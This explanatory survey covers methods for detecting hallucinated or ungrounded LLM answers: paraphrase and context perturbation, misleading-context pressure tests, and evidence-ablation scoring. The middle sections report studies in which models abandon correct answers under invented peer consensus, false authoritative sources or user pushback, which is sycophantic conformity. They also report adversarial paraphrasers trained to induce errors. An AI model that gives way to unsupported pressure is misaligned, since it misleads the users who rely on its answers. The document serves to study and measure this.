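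Some errors are small enough to miss on a quick reading. *Say It Another Way* (2025) lists paraphrases that human annotators rejected. In one, "the family with young kids" became "the family alongside young kids", which is odd English and no longer makes the children part of the family.

An automatic check that a rewording keeps the original meaning can also fail. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) used one language model to reword benchmark problems and another to discard any rewording that changed the correct answer. They did not compare the second model's decisions with human judgement. One of their problems gives the thickness of two books in millimetres, describes two more books relative to those, and asks for the total. An accepted rewording turned the problem into a series of questions, and the model Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. The paper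 shows only part of this rewording, and that part contains no measurements. If the full version also left them out, Phi-4 was right and the second model should have discarded the rewording.

### Correct answers that change

Rewording a model's input without changing its meaning can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Yu and colleagues trained a small paraphrasing model, Hallucination-R1, to find such cases. The first stage of training rewarded paraphrases that kept the meaning and varied the wording. The second stage also rewarded paraphrases that led a question-answering model into an error.

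Yu and colleagues then tested it on questions each model had originally answered correctly. They counted a failure only if the judge accepted the paraphrase as equivalent and the new answer was wrong. The models answered without random sampling, so random word choice can't explain the changes. Each cell shows the failure rate for one paraphrase, followed by the share of questions with a failure on at least one of five paraphrases.

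| Model answering | SimpleQuestions | PopQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8% / 73.7% | 37.3% / 81.5% | 45.5% / 85.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% / 50.3% | 49.8% / 65.4% | 41.9% / 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% / 26.0% | 8.3% / 17.6% | 6.2% / 14.6% |

GPT-5 was far more stable than the others, but between a seventh and a quarter of its correct answers still failed under at least one of the five paraphrases. The paraphraser was rewarded in training for causing failures, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Some failures may also have occurred because a paraphrase changed the question's meaning. The automatic judge accepted 87.5% of the first paraphrases on TruthfulQA, while human annotators accepted 83% in a sample of 100 questions. That 4.5-point gap could account for much of GPT-5's 6.2%.

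Ordinary paraphrases also change answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on strictly vetted paraphrases not designed to cause errors. They also turned off random sampling. GPT-4.1's results differed between wordings on 29.7% of questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and on 15.1% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. Its average accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points on SimpleQA and 4.3 on GSM8K, because some wrong answers became right.

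This instability affects how a tester should score the results. Thakur and colleagues gave eight open models an average of about 20 wordings of each problem. On GSM8K, Phi-4 answered 93.4% of the original problems correctly but only 38.2% correctly under every wording. A detector that flagged any change in correctness would therefore flag 59% of Phi-4's correct answers. The SAC3 score avoids this by using the share of answers that differ, so a correct answer can still pass despite an occasional failure.

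The type of rewording matters too. In Thakur and colleagues' tests, splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% of correct answers wrong, while adding white space made 11.7% wrong. The most damaging changes were largely the same across the eight models. High confidence offered limited protection. Of the correct answers to which the models had assigned the highest token probabilities, 18.5% became wrong after rewording.

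### Adding an irrelevant sentence

The tester can also leave the question as it is and put a sentence in front of it. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, call their version cross-contextual consistency, or C3. For example, they put "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. The sentence they put before "What EP did Rosalía release in 2019?" said that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career.

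Wu and colleagues require the added sentence to stay on the topic of the question, neither support nor contradict any answer, and do more than restate the question. For the question about diabetes treatment, "Hospitals often write to a patient's family doctor" would probably qualify. "Doctors often start with metformin" is on topic but hints at an answer, which makes it misleading context.

GPT-4.1 wrote the sentences. Its instructions asked for 5 to 15 words and for names and numbers that did not appear in the question. Wu and colleagues then checked each requirement:

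- To check the topic, they showed a separate model only the added sentences and asked it to match each one to one of six broad subject areas. It chose the intended area for about 96% of them.
- To check neutrality, they counted correct answers with and without the additions on high-school statistics questions, using 26 models. The differences centred near zero, so the additions did not consistently help or hurt.
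- To check variety, they compared numerical representations of the sentences and rejected any sentence too similar to one they already had. They set the limit at a similarity of 0.8124, because 95% of pairs of GPT-4.1's own paraphrases scored above it.

The neutrality check is the weakest of the three. If half the sentences hinted at the correct answer and half at a wrong one, the average difference could still be zero. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the check doesn't prove each sentence neutral, and they ran it on only one of their six benchmarks.

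### Comparing two sets of answers

For each question, Wu and colleagues collected 30 answers to the original prompt and 30 answers to prompts with an added sentence, all at temperature 1. They then compared the two distributions of answers:

C3 = 1 − D(P, Q)

Here P is the distribution of answers to the original prompt, Q is the distribution with the added sentences, and D is a distance between them on a scale from 0 to 1. The definition allows different distances. A simple one is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's share in P and its share in Q.

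Suppose all 30 original answers are A, while the 30 answers with added sentences include 15 A, 9 B and 6 C. The shares are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so

D = ½ (|1 − 0.5| + |0 − 0.3| + |0 − 0.2|) = 0.5

and the consistency across contexts is 0.5. Resampling would find nothing wrong. Self-consistency, the rate at which pairs of answers to the original prompt agree, is 1, and semantic entropy is zero.

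Wu and colleagues mainly used another distance, maximum mean discrepancy. For answers that either match or don't, its square is the sum of the squared differences between the shares, which in the example is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. They halve that figure and subtract it from 1, which gives a C3 of 0.81. A tester therefore can't use a threshold set for one distance with the other.

Neither distance detects uncertainty that is the same in both conditions. If the answers split 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in both, the distance is zero and C3 is 1. Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler score that avoids this problem, the probability that an answer from one condition matches an answer from the other. It gives 0.5 in the first example and 0.38 in this one. On SimpleQA its AUROC was 0.813, only 0.01 lower than the main version's 0.823.

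### How well C3 works

Wu and colleagues compared C3 with self-consistency on six benchmarks, using 16 models. AUROC here measures how well a score separates questions a model answers correctly at least half the time from the rest.

| Benchmark | Task | Self-consistency | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Arithmetic word problems | 0.861 | 0.917 |
| FActScore | Biographies | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval | Writing code | 0.812 | 0.847 |
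| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 0.792 | 0.823 |
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple-choice common sense | 0.643 | 0.722 |
| MMLU High School Statistics | Multiple-choice statistics | 0.577 | 0.597 |

C3 had the higher average on every benchmark, but most of the gains were modest, and on statistics neither method did much better than guessing. Results also varied by model. On SimpleQA, C3 beat self-consistency for ten models, tied for one and lost for five, including GPT-4.1 and both Gemini models. A tester who uses one of those five models might do better with plain resampling.

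The comparison may also favour C3 by giving it more answers. C3 used 60 answers per question, but Wu and colleagues don't state how many self-consistency used. If it used 30, C3 had twice as much data. However, the paper's estimates of model behaviour stabilised after about 20 samples, which suggests that extra answers would not have helped self-consistency much. Giving both methods 60 answers would remove this possible advantage.

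Wu and colleagues also report that rewording did worse than self-consistency on all six benchmarks, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. They attribute this partly to rewordings that drifted from the original meaning. However, on SVAMP, the AUROC for rewording is exactly 0.020 lower than for self-consistency in all 16 models. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce that pattern, so the comparison is weak evidence against rewording.

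The source of the added sentences made little difference. On SimpleQA, C3 scored 0.823 with sentences from GPT-4.1 and 0.833 with sentences from the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B produced 6,000 acceptable sentences in about 32 minutes on a single graphics processor. With random snippets of web text, C3 still scored 0.801, slightly above self-consistency. On-topic sentences seem to help somewhat, but the method can work without them.

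### Four kinds of question

C3 can also help diagnose a benchmark whose correct answers are known. Wu and colleagues averaged each question's accuracy and C3 over the 16 models, then split the questions at the median of each measure.

| | Answers stay stable | Answers shift |
|---|---|---|
| Higher accuracy | Mastered | Brittle |
| Lower accuracy | Biased | Unlearned |

SimpleQA questions were mostly unlearned, while many in CommonsenseQA and HumanEval were mastered. HumanEval also had a sizeable group of brittle questions. Wu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models may have been trained on these problems and learned surface patterns instead of how to solve them. The statistics questions included a noticeable group of biased ones, which models kept answering wrongly whatever sentence was added. This would help explain why C3 did so poorly on the statistics questions.

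The labels are relative, because splitting at the median always puts half of the questions in the "higher accuracy" row, however well the models did. Someone checking a new answer also cannot use the labels, because telling a biased question from a mastered one requires knowing the correct answer.

### Building a set of neutral variations

The studies above suggest a procedure for preparing variations before using them to judge an answer:

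1. Write down what must stay the same, including the names, numbers, conditions and exact information requested. For the diabetes question, this includes "if any".
2. Generate more variations than necessary. Ask for changes in vocabulary and sentence structure, and avoid drastic changes such as splitting the question into parts. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also told its paraphrasing model to avoid negations, which can easily reverse a question.
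3. Remove obvious failures automatically. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) rejects empty outputs, exact copies, duplicates and anything that doesn't end in a question mark. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) requires the same numbers as the original. That rule catches a change from "8 days" to "72 hours", but it also rejects a harmless change from "30 minutes" to "half an hour".
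4. Remove near copies. Faghih and colleagues kept a paraphrase only if it shared less than 80% of its words with the original, measured against the shorter of the two. Skip this step for added sentences, since the question itself doesn't change, and compare those sentences with one another instead.
5. Check the meaning in two ways. Faghih and colleagues used a language model as a judge and then a two-way entailment check. Thakur and colleagues asked whether someone who had never seen the original would reach the same answer from the new version alone. For an added sentence, ask whether it makes any answer more or less likely.
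6. Have people review a sample. Annotators agreed with Faghih and colleagues' checks on 92 to 98% of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the dataset. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), which relied on a specialised paraphrasing model for some of its data, recommends more rigorous validation in future work.
7. Try the variations on questions with known answers. Look at each type of variation separately, because an overall average can hide one type that helps and another that hurts. Drop any type that often breaks correct answers.
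8. Choose the number of variations and keep it fixed. Zhang and colleagues saw little improvement beyond five rewordings. In Thakur and colleagues' tests, one variation found only 30% of the problems on which the full set changed the result, while five found 74% and ten found 93%. Five is a reasonable minimum, and ten is better if the cost allows.

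## Adding context that points to a wrong answer

A harsher test adds context that names or hints at a wrong answer. Suppose a model has read the hospital letter and replied that the woman received amoxicillin. The tester adds "Two other reviewers think it was doxycycline" and asks again. The letter still names amoxicillin, so a grounded answer should stay the same.

If the added text is instead a pharmacy note from the next day that records a switch to doxycycline, the model should take the note into account. The tester therefore has to decide before the test which answer would be right given the added text. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) uses this rule in a benchmark. The target answer stays the same when a user applies pressure without evidence, but changes when a supplied passage contradicts the model's knowledge. Giving in to the user and ignoring the passage both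 count as errors.

### Confident answers and a false consensus

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested whether a model that gives the same answer every time it is sampled keeps that answer when the context points to a wrong one. They collected 995 factual questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model, answered correctly in all 30 samples. Before each question, they placed an invented exchange in which other AI systems all gave the same plausible wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis when the other systems in the exchange gave his name.

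The main experiments used 2,000 questions, four models and two kinds of pressure. In the first, the prompt described the model as the last participant in a group task and listed the other participants' responses. In the second, the prompt attributed information to a source with low authority (a post on a conspiracy forum), medium authority (a popular technology blog) or high authority (a biography in the journal *Nature* backed by "verified documents"). The medium- and high-authority sources harmed the models' answers more than the forum post did.

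Both kinds of pressure came in two forms:

- **False claims.** The peers name the wrong answer, or the source takes true statements about the right answer and puts the wrong name in them.
- **True but distracting facts.** The peers or the source give accurate information about the wrong answer, without claiming that it answers the question.

True statements alone can mislead a model. One model correctly answered that Queen Emma founded the Queen's Medical Center in Hawaii with King Kamehameha IV. It changed its answer to Queen Victoria after a single peer confirmed that Victoria had reigned over the United Kingdom. Removing false statements from the context would not have prevented this error.

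Models are usually more accurate when their peers don't all agree on the wrong answer. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy improved markedly when one of six peers gave the right answer. The effect may depend on the model's size. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed less as soon as one of seven peers was right, while smaller models barely improved until the correct peers were close to a majority.

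### The neighbour-consistency score

Xu and colleagues suggest that misleading context changes a model's answer more easily when the model has memorised a fact in isolation than when it also knows related facts. They test this with neighbour questions, which ask about those related facts. For instance, the model that named Queen Emma every time answered "no" when asked whether Emma is remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii.

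Some neighbour questions ask about an attribute of the correct answer, some about a logical consequence of it, and others ask the model to tell it apart from similar candidates. Each fact had about eight of them on average. A language model wrote the questions, and Xu and colleagues kept only those that passed automatic checks, a web search and a vote by three human reviewers. The score, which they call Neighbor-Consistency Belief, is

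S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p is the share of samples that answer the original question correctly, p₁ to pₘ are the same shares for the neighbour questions, and m is the number of neighbours. The second factor is a geometric mean, which keeps facts with different numbers of neighbours comparable.

Suppose a model always answers the original question correctly, and answers four neighbours correctly 100%, 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. The score is (1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/4), or about 0.52, while an ordinary average would give 0.70. If the model always gets one neighbour wrong, the score is zero.

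Xu and colleagues took the facts that each model had answered correctly in every sample, ranked them by this score, and compared the top and bottom 35%. The table shows the percentage by which accuracy fell after one piece of interfering text.

| Model | Peers, high-scoring facts | Peers, low-scoring facts | Sources, high-scoring facts | Sources, low-scoring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 | 25.7 | 12.8 | 20.5 |
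| Qwen3-30B | 17.6 | 28.8 | 14.6 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 11.3 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| OLMo2-32B | 18.7 | 28.3 | 11.8 | 19.3 |

In every comparison, accuracy fell less on high-scoring facts than on low-scoring ones, but it still fell by more than a tenth. The score may partly measure how familiar a fact is. Another language model rated the high-scoring facts as easier and more popular, giving them about 7 out of 10 for popularity, against about 4 for the low-scoring facts.

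These drops are much smaller than the one in the 995-question test, where all the peers agreed on the wrong answer. The number of peers doesn't fully explain the gap. When Xu and colleagues later gave Qwen3-30B a unanimous group of wrong peers, its accuracy was 81% on high-scoring facts and 62% on low-scoring ones, still far above the 33.8% in the first test. They don't explain the difference or state how many peers the first test used. The 33.8% is best read as the result of one harsh prompt, and other prompts may lower accuracy much less.

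The score also can't check a new answer by itself, because the tester needs the correct answers to the original question and all its neighbours. Looking up only the original answer would take less effort. The score can show for which known facts misleading context would easily change the model's answer.

### What a change of answer shows

All 995 original answers were correct, so a detector that raised an alarm at any change would have falsely flagged about two-thirds of them. The share could be higher, because Xu and colleagues left refusals out of their accuracy figures, and a refusal is also a change.

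The experiment included no wrong answers, so it can't show how much more often wrong answers change. Even if all of them did, a change would multiply the odds of an error by only about 1.5 (1 ÷ 0.66), because 66% of correct answers also changed under that prompt. An unchanged answer might be more informative, since it would be good evidence of correctness if a third of correct answers stay the same and almost no wrong ones do. Testers would need to measure both rates on their own model before relying on this.

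A model that changes its answer may have been unsure from the start. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured the uncertainty of seven models by sampling their answers to multiple-choice questions repeatedly. It then offered each model an additional wrong option and asked if it would switch. The table compares how often models switched on questions where they had been certain (every sample agreed) and on questions where the samples had varied.

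| Subject | Average of seven models, certain → uncertain | GPT-5.4, certain → uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% → 39.6% | 16.6% → 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% → 35.1% | 9.8% → 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% → 37.6% | 5.5% → 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% → 29.9% | 13.9% → 29.9% |

For GPT-5.4, switching answers was a fairly good sign of uncertainty in economics and almost no sign of it in medical diagnosis. Resampling already detects this kind of uncertainty without the risk of misleading the model. Adding pressure is worthwhile only if it separates right from wrong among the answers that appear certain under resampling, and Guo and colleagues did not test that.

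Models also give in to wrong answers more often in subjects they know less about. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open models by showing them four peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, 54.8% on the difficult science questions of GPQA, and 71.0% on SimpleQA. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, the correlation between accuracy and conformity was −0.92.

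Some of the abandoned answers were probably lucky guesses. To reduce their influence, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at correct answers that had survived one wrong peer. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. The high rate on SimpleQA is the most worrying for detection, because testers often want to check short facts such as names and dates. A model can check its peers' answer to a calculation by reworking it, but it can't work out a date that way.

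When a model gives way to a user, researchers often call it sycophancy and attribute it to training that rewards models for pleasing people. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that much of it is ordinary updating on new information, in which the model gives the user's claim too much weight. The four models they tested (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5) also followed false claims attributed to other sources, more often when the source seemed more reliable. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, which is hard to explain if the model is mainly trying to please the user.

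The same study shows why pressure test results are hard to compare between models. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestions came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%, although half of the suggestions were correct. A detector based on changed answers would flag Sonnet 5 far more often than Opus 5, mostly because Sonnet 5 adopts suggestions more readily.

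A training experiment by Xu and colleagues also shows that stability is distinct from knowledge. They taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts that were new to the model. Training on paraphrased questions and answers brought its accuracy to 92.4%, but only 30.9% remained under pressure. Training it to give the same answer when various texts preceded the question brought almost the same accuracy, 93.0%, and 60.6% remained under pressure.

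### Confidence after a model gives way

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (AAAI 2026), Zhou, Medina and Chawla found that a misled model often doesn't become less certain. They sampled 15 answers to each question with no passage, with a correct passage, and with a passage that a language model had rewritten to include plausible errors. The three models had 7 to 12 billion parameters.

They measured the uncertainty of each token from the raw scores that the model gives its leading candidates before it converts them to probabilities:

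uncertainty = K ÷ Σ(aₖ + 1)

Here K is the number of candidates and aₖ is the kth candidate's score, so higher scores mean lower uncertainty. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was asked who the US president was and gave the outdated answer "Joe Biden". When given the false statement that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it answered "Oliver". The five scores Zhou and colleagues list for each case give an uncertainty of about 0.045 for "Joe Biden" and 0.033 for "Oliver", so the model was more confident in the invented name.

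Zhou and colleagues then looked at questions that the models mostly answered correctly without a passage and mostly got wrong with a false one. With the false passage, the uncertainty of the most confident tokens stayed low or fell further in all three models. This makes sense because an answer taken from a false passage is grounded in that passage, even though it isn't factual. They also trained classifiers on the models' internal states, which generally detected errors better than token uncertainty did, but they tested these only on questions without added context.

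Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Attention*, studied what happens when such text accumulates. They put TruthfulQA questions to six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, first without context and then over 15 rounds that each added a snippet. In one series of rounds, the snippets were mostly accurate with a few subtle errors, and in the other they were misleading or distracting. With the mostly accurate snippets, the share of answers labelled as hallucinated went from 78–90% after the first snippet to 90–92% after the last. With the misleading or distracting ones, it went from 88–96% to 100%.

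These figures are weak evidence, for several reasons:

- An answer counted as hallucinated if any one of three automatic checks flagged it. One check flagged any name or number missing from the reference answers, even if it was correct. The labelling rules in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) explicitly exclude such cases.
- Every rate in the results is a multiple of 2%, which suggests a sample of 50 questions, although TruthfulQA has 817. A rise from 86% to 92% would then be only three questions.
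- From the seventh round on, all six models have the same average similarity to the reference answers, to four decimal places. Six sets of separate answers would hardly produce that. The injected text itself may have entered the scores.

Xu and colleagues provide better evidence on the effect of adding more opposing text. When they increased it from one item to ten, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 76% to 60% on low-scoring facts and from 90% to 80% on high-scoring ones.

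### When to use misleading context

Fragility still matters when a model reads documents that nobody has checked. A search assistant may know the right answer but repeat a wrong one from a web page. The user sees only the final answer, so an error from the page is as bad for them as one from ignorance. Shapira and colleagues found that models were particularly likely to follow a false answer presented as the result of a lookup tool, so developers of systems that search or call tools have good reason to run this test.

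This test is best used to compare models, prompts or whole systems on questions with known answers. The tester should measure both how often false text changes correct answers and how often correct text fixes wrong ones, because a system can do well on the first measure by ignoring its context. Hussain and Nielbo found that when a prompt asked models to reflect before answering, the models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their correct MMLU answers when peers were wrong, but were 15.3 points less likely to accept a correction when peers were right.

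The wrong answer needs to be plausible but clearly wrong. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to choose a missing word after ten invented participants had all picked the same one. When the participants chose a word that the model sometimes wrote unprompted, that word's share of the model's answers rose by 49 percentage points on average. There was no shift when the word had a very different meaning from the model's favourite. A far-fetched wrong answer will therefore let almost every answer pass the test, while one that is nearly right will overturn many good answers. The task had no single correct word, so the figures may not carry over to factual questions.

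The tester should also run the same questions with a neutral addition, as in C3, and with a challenge that suggests no answer. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers. Without these controls, the tester can't tell how much of the change is due to the wrong answer in the added text.

Resampling and neutral variations are better first choices for checking a single new answer. If a tester does add misleading text and the answer changes, they should look the answer up and never replace it with the new one, which the added text suggested.

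## Removing the evidence an answer should rest on

Many AI systems write from documents supplied with the request. For example, a clinical assistant summarises a letter, and a search assistant retrieves passages and answers from them (retrieval-augmented generation). A tester can run a dependence test on such a system by removing or altering the documents and checking whether the output changes.

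The tester can measure this reaction by re-scoring the original answer without the evidence, which requires token log-probabilities. Another method, which needs only text, is to ask the question again without the evidence and compare the two answers.

### From comparing documents to scoring answers

An early version of the idea, factual ablation, tests a whole model. West, Quirk and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Factually Grounded Content Transfer with Factual Ablation*, expected a model to satisfy

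P(y | x, g) > P(y | x, g′)

where y is a sentence, x is the text before it, g is a document that supports the sentence, and g′ is a similar document that supports less of it. They took 710 examples from Wikipedia edits in which someone had replaced both a sentence and the news article it cited. GPT-2, an early language model, preferred the right article in 84.5% of them without any training for the task. When the sentence had to be more than 1,000 times as probable with the right article, the pass rate fell to 54.5%. Versions trained for the task did only slightly better on the easy requirement, but passed 64.5% to 76.1% of the time on the strict one.

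In a smaller handmade set, the two documents differed only in a number or a date. The untrained model passed 78.0% of the time, but only 2.4% when the sentence had to be more than 100 times as probable. Almost any model reacts a little when the evidence changes, so a detector has to measure the size of the reaction.

In *Decoupled Context Processing for Context Augmented Language Modeling*, Li, Guo and Kumar (2022) removed every retrieved passage that contained their model's answer, then asked the question again. The model had originally answered 3,610 questions, and in 3,354 cases its answer appeared in at least one passage. After the removal, it switched to another answer from the remaining passages in 2,765 of these cases, switched to an answer from outside them in 261, and repeated its original answer in 291. The researchers excluded the other 37. They report the 2,765 cases as 76%, which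 fits the total of 3,610 questions, but they are 82% of the 3,354 cases tested. The original answers in those 2,765 cases were right 51.5% of the time, compared with 35.4% for the rest. Answers that depended on the passages were therefore more often right, though nearly half of them were still wrong.

The step from testing models to scoring a single answer came with PMI-Faith, which Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, defined as

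log P(r | d, h) − log P(r | h)

Here r is a chatbot's reply, d is the document and h is the conversation so far. Both terms include the conversation because a reply such as "Yes, in 1998" makes sense only after a question. On BEGIN, a set of human-labelled replies, PMI-Faith identified the fully supported ones with an AUROC of 0.907. Leaving out the conversation lowered this to 0.861, and simple word overlap with the document reached 0.804. The task was probably easier than detecting invented claims, because the unsupported class also included generic replies, which depend little on any document.

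Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *ConSens*, compare perplexities instead. A word's perplexity is the inverse of its probability, so a word with a probability of 0.01 has a perplexity of 100. If P₀ is the answer's average perplexity without the evidence and P₁ the average with it, their score simplifies to

ConSens = (P₀ − P₁) ÷ (P₀ + P₁)

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a high score means the evidence made the answer more likely. The average perplexity leaves out words from the question and common words such as "the", which the evidence hardly affects. In one example, the answer to a question about David Baker describes him as "a biochemist and computational biologist". The average perplexity is about 3,978 without evidence and 186 with a sentence about his work on proteins, which gives a score of 0.91. A sentence about an English footballer of the same name gives −0.94 because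 it makes the answer less likely than it is with no evidence.

ConSens separated answers written with a Wikipedia passage from answers written without it at an AUROC of 0.92. The test did not include answers only partly based on the passage, but a real summary may contain one invented sentence among ten good ones.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) estimates which parts of the evidence led to a statement. It removes random combinations of sentences from the evidence and records how the statement's probability changes. It then fits a linear model that gives each sentence a weight, using a method that sets most weights to zero because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. One example needed 32 random combinations for a text of 98 sentences, while removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98 runs.

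### Scoring each sentence with and without its evidence

Bouke puts these ideas together in a procedure that checks each sentence of a fixed answer:

1. Divide the evidence into passages and the answer into sentences. Bouke used five passages.
2. Have a scoring model compute the log-probability of every token in the answer, given the question and all the passages.
3. Repeat with no passages.
4. Repeat with each passage removed in turn.
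5. Average the token log-probabilities over each sentence and compare the results.

If L(C) is the sentence's mean token log-probability when the scoring model receives the passages C, the two main measures are

likelihood gap = L(all passages) − L(no passages)

largest leave-one-out drop = maximum over k of [L(all passages) − L(all passages except k)]

A small gap between the results with and without the evidence suggests that the sentence may be ungrounded. The sentence seems to depend most on the passage whose removal causes the largest drop, so the tester can show that passage to a reviewer as possible support.

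Suppose the sentence "She is taking amoxicillin for pneumonia" has a mean log-probability of −0.4 with the hospital letter and −2.1 without it. The gap is 1.7, so its tokens were typically about 5.5 times as probable with the letter (e^1.7). The invented sentence about metformin scores −1.0 with the letter and −1.2 without it, a gap of 0.2 or a factor of only 1.2, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag it. The score with the letter is not enough by itself, because a more fluent invention might also score −0.4 with the letter. If it scored −0.6 without the letter, its gap would still be 0.2.

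The leave-one-out drop can behave quite differently from the gap. Suppose passage A of the letter describes the treatment and passage B lists the medicines at discharge. The amoxicillin sentence might score as follows, first when only A names the drug and then when both passages do.

| Passages supplied | Amoxicillin, named in A only | Amoxicillin, named in A and B | Invented metformin |
|---|---|---|---|
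| All | −0.4 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| None | −2.1 | −2.1 | −1.2 |
| All except A | −1.9 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| All except B | −0.4 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| **Likelihood gap** | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| **Largest drop** | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When both passages name the drug, removing only one changes little, so the largest drop is the same for the supported sentence as for the invented one. The gap still separates the two sentences because it measures the effect of removing both passages at once. Bouke's basic detector therefore uses only the gap, which needs two scoring runs.

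Repetition within the answer can also reduce the gap, because the earlier sentences stay in place while the model scores the later ones. If a summary mentions amoxicillin twice, the first mention makes the second easy to predict even without the letter. A tester who flags a sentence should check whether it repeats an earlier one.

### How well the gap finds unsupported sentences

Bouke tested the method on three datasets whose labels record whether the supplied text supports each sentence, so the results concern groundedness directly, unlike most results for resampling and rewording. RAGTruth contains summaries, descriptions of structured data and answers to questions. TofuEval contains meeting summaries, and RAGBench contains short answers to questions in six fields. The table gives the AUROC for single sentences, with a 14-billion-parameter scoring model.

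| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood gap alone | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Gap, leave-one-out and other measures, combined by a trained classifier | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| Entailment classifier | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| MiniCheck, a trained fact-checker | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language model asked to judge each sentence | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

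The gap was clearly useful on the first two datasets, but the judge did better on all three. Adding the gap and the related measures to the judge didn't improve it, and on TofuEval lowered its AUROC from 0.881 to 0.851. Adding them to the weaker checks improved those checks by 0.03 to 0.07 on RAGTruth. A tester who can have a good model judge every sentence has little reason to add the gap.

Bouke attributes the poor result on RAGBench to answers that the scoring model had already learned. The combined detector scored 0.800 on the questions in RAGTruth, so question answering itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Bouke also cut long inputs to fit a fixed limit, which shortened 23.4% of the RAGBench cases and may have lowered the score. If the supporting passage falls beyond the limit, a supported sentence will look ungrounded to any method that uses the shortened text.

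Scoring sentences separately helped on all three datasets. When Bouke gave every sentence the gap of its whole answer, the AUROC fell to 0.690 on RAGTruth, 0.668 on TofuEval and 0.535 on RAGBench. Averaging over an answer hides isolated errors. If nine sentences of equal length have a gap of 1.7 and a tenth has a gap of 0.2, the answer's average is 1.55, close to that of a clean answer. The lowest sentence gap is also better than the average for detecting whether an answer contains any unsupported sentence. When Bouke ranked whole answers by their lowest gap, the AUROC was 0.814 on RAGTruth and 0.697 on TofuEval, compared with 0.736 and 0.608 for the average gap.

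The main attraction of the gap is how little computation it needs. With a scoring model of 1.5 billion parameters, it used about 429 billion arithmetic operations per sentence, one forty-seventh of the judge's 20,376 billion, and scored 0.717 on RAGTruth. The combined detector with the 14-billion-parameter model loses most of that advantage, since it used 17,897 billion. MiniCheck is a stronger rival, scoring 0.831 with only 717 billion operations. The gap makes most sense where no suitable trained fact-checker exists, for instance in a specialist field or a less common language, though Bouke tested only English.

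Bouke also checked whether the passage with the largest drop supported the sentence. Three people graded the passages returned for 120 grounded sentences. They found full support in 58% of cases and at least partial support in 82.5%. In a separate sample, an automatic judge found at least partial support in 88.1% of the returned passages, against 16.4% of passages picked at random. These figures cover grounded sentences only. The calculation also returns a passage for an invented sentence, because one drop is always the largest. Showing that passage as a source could mislead a reviewer.

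### Supported sentences that look ungrounded

Removing a passage that supports an answer may change nothing if the model learned the same fact in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage saying that a certain command works in version 1 of pandas, a programming library. A model that learned the command in training may give the same answer without the passage. A low attribution score can therefore mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content.

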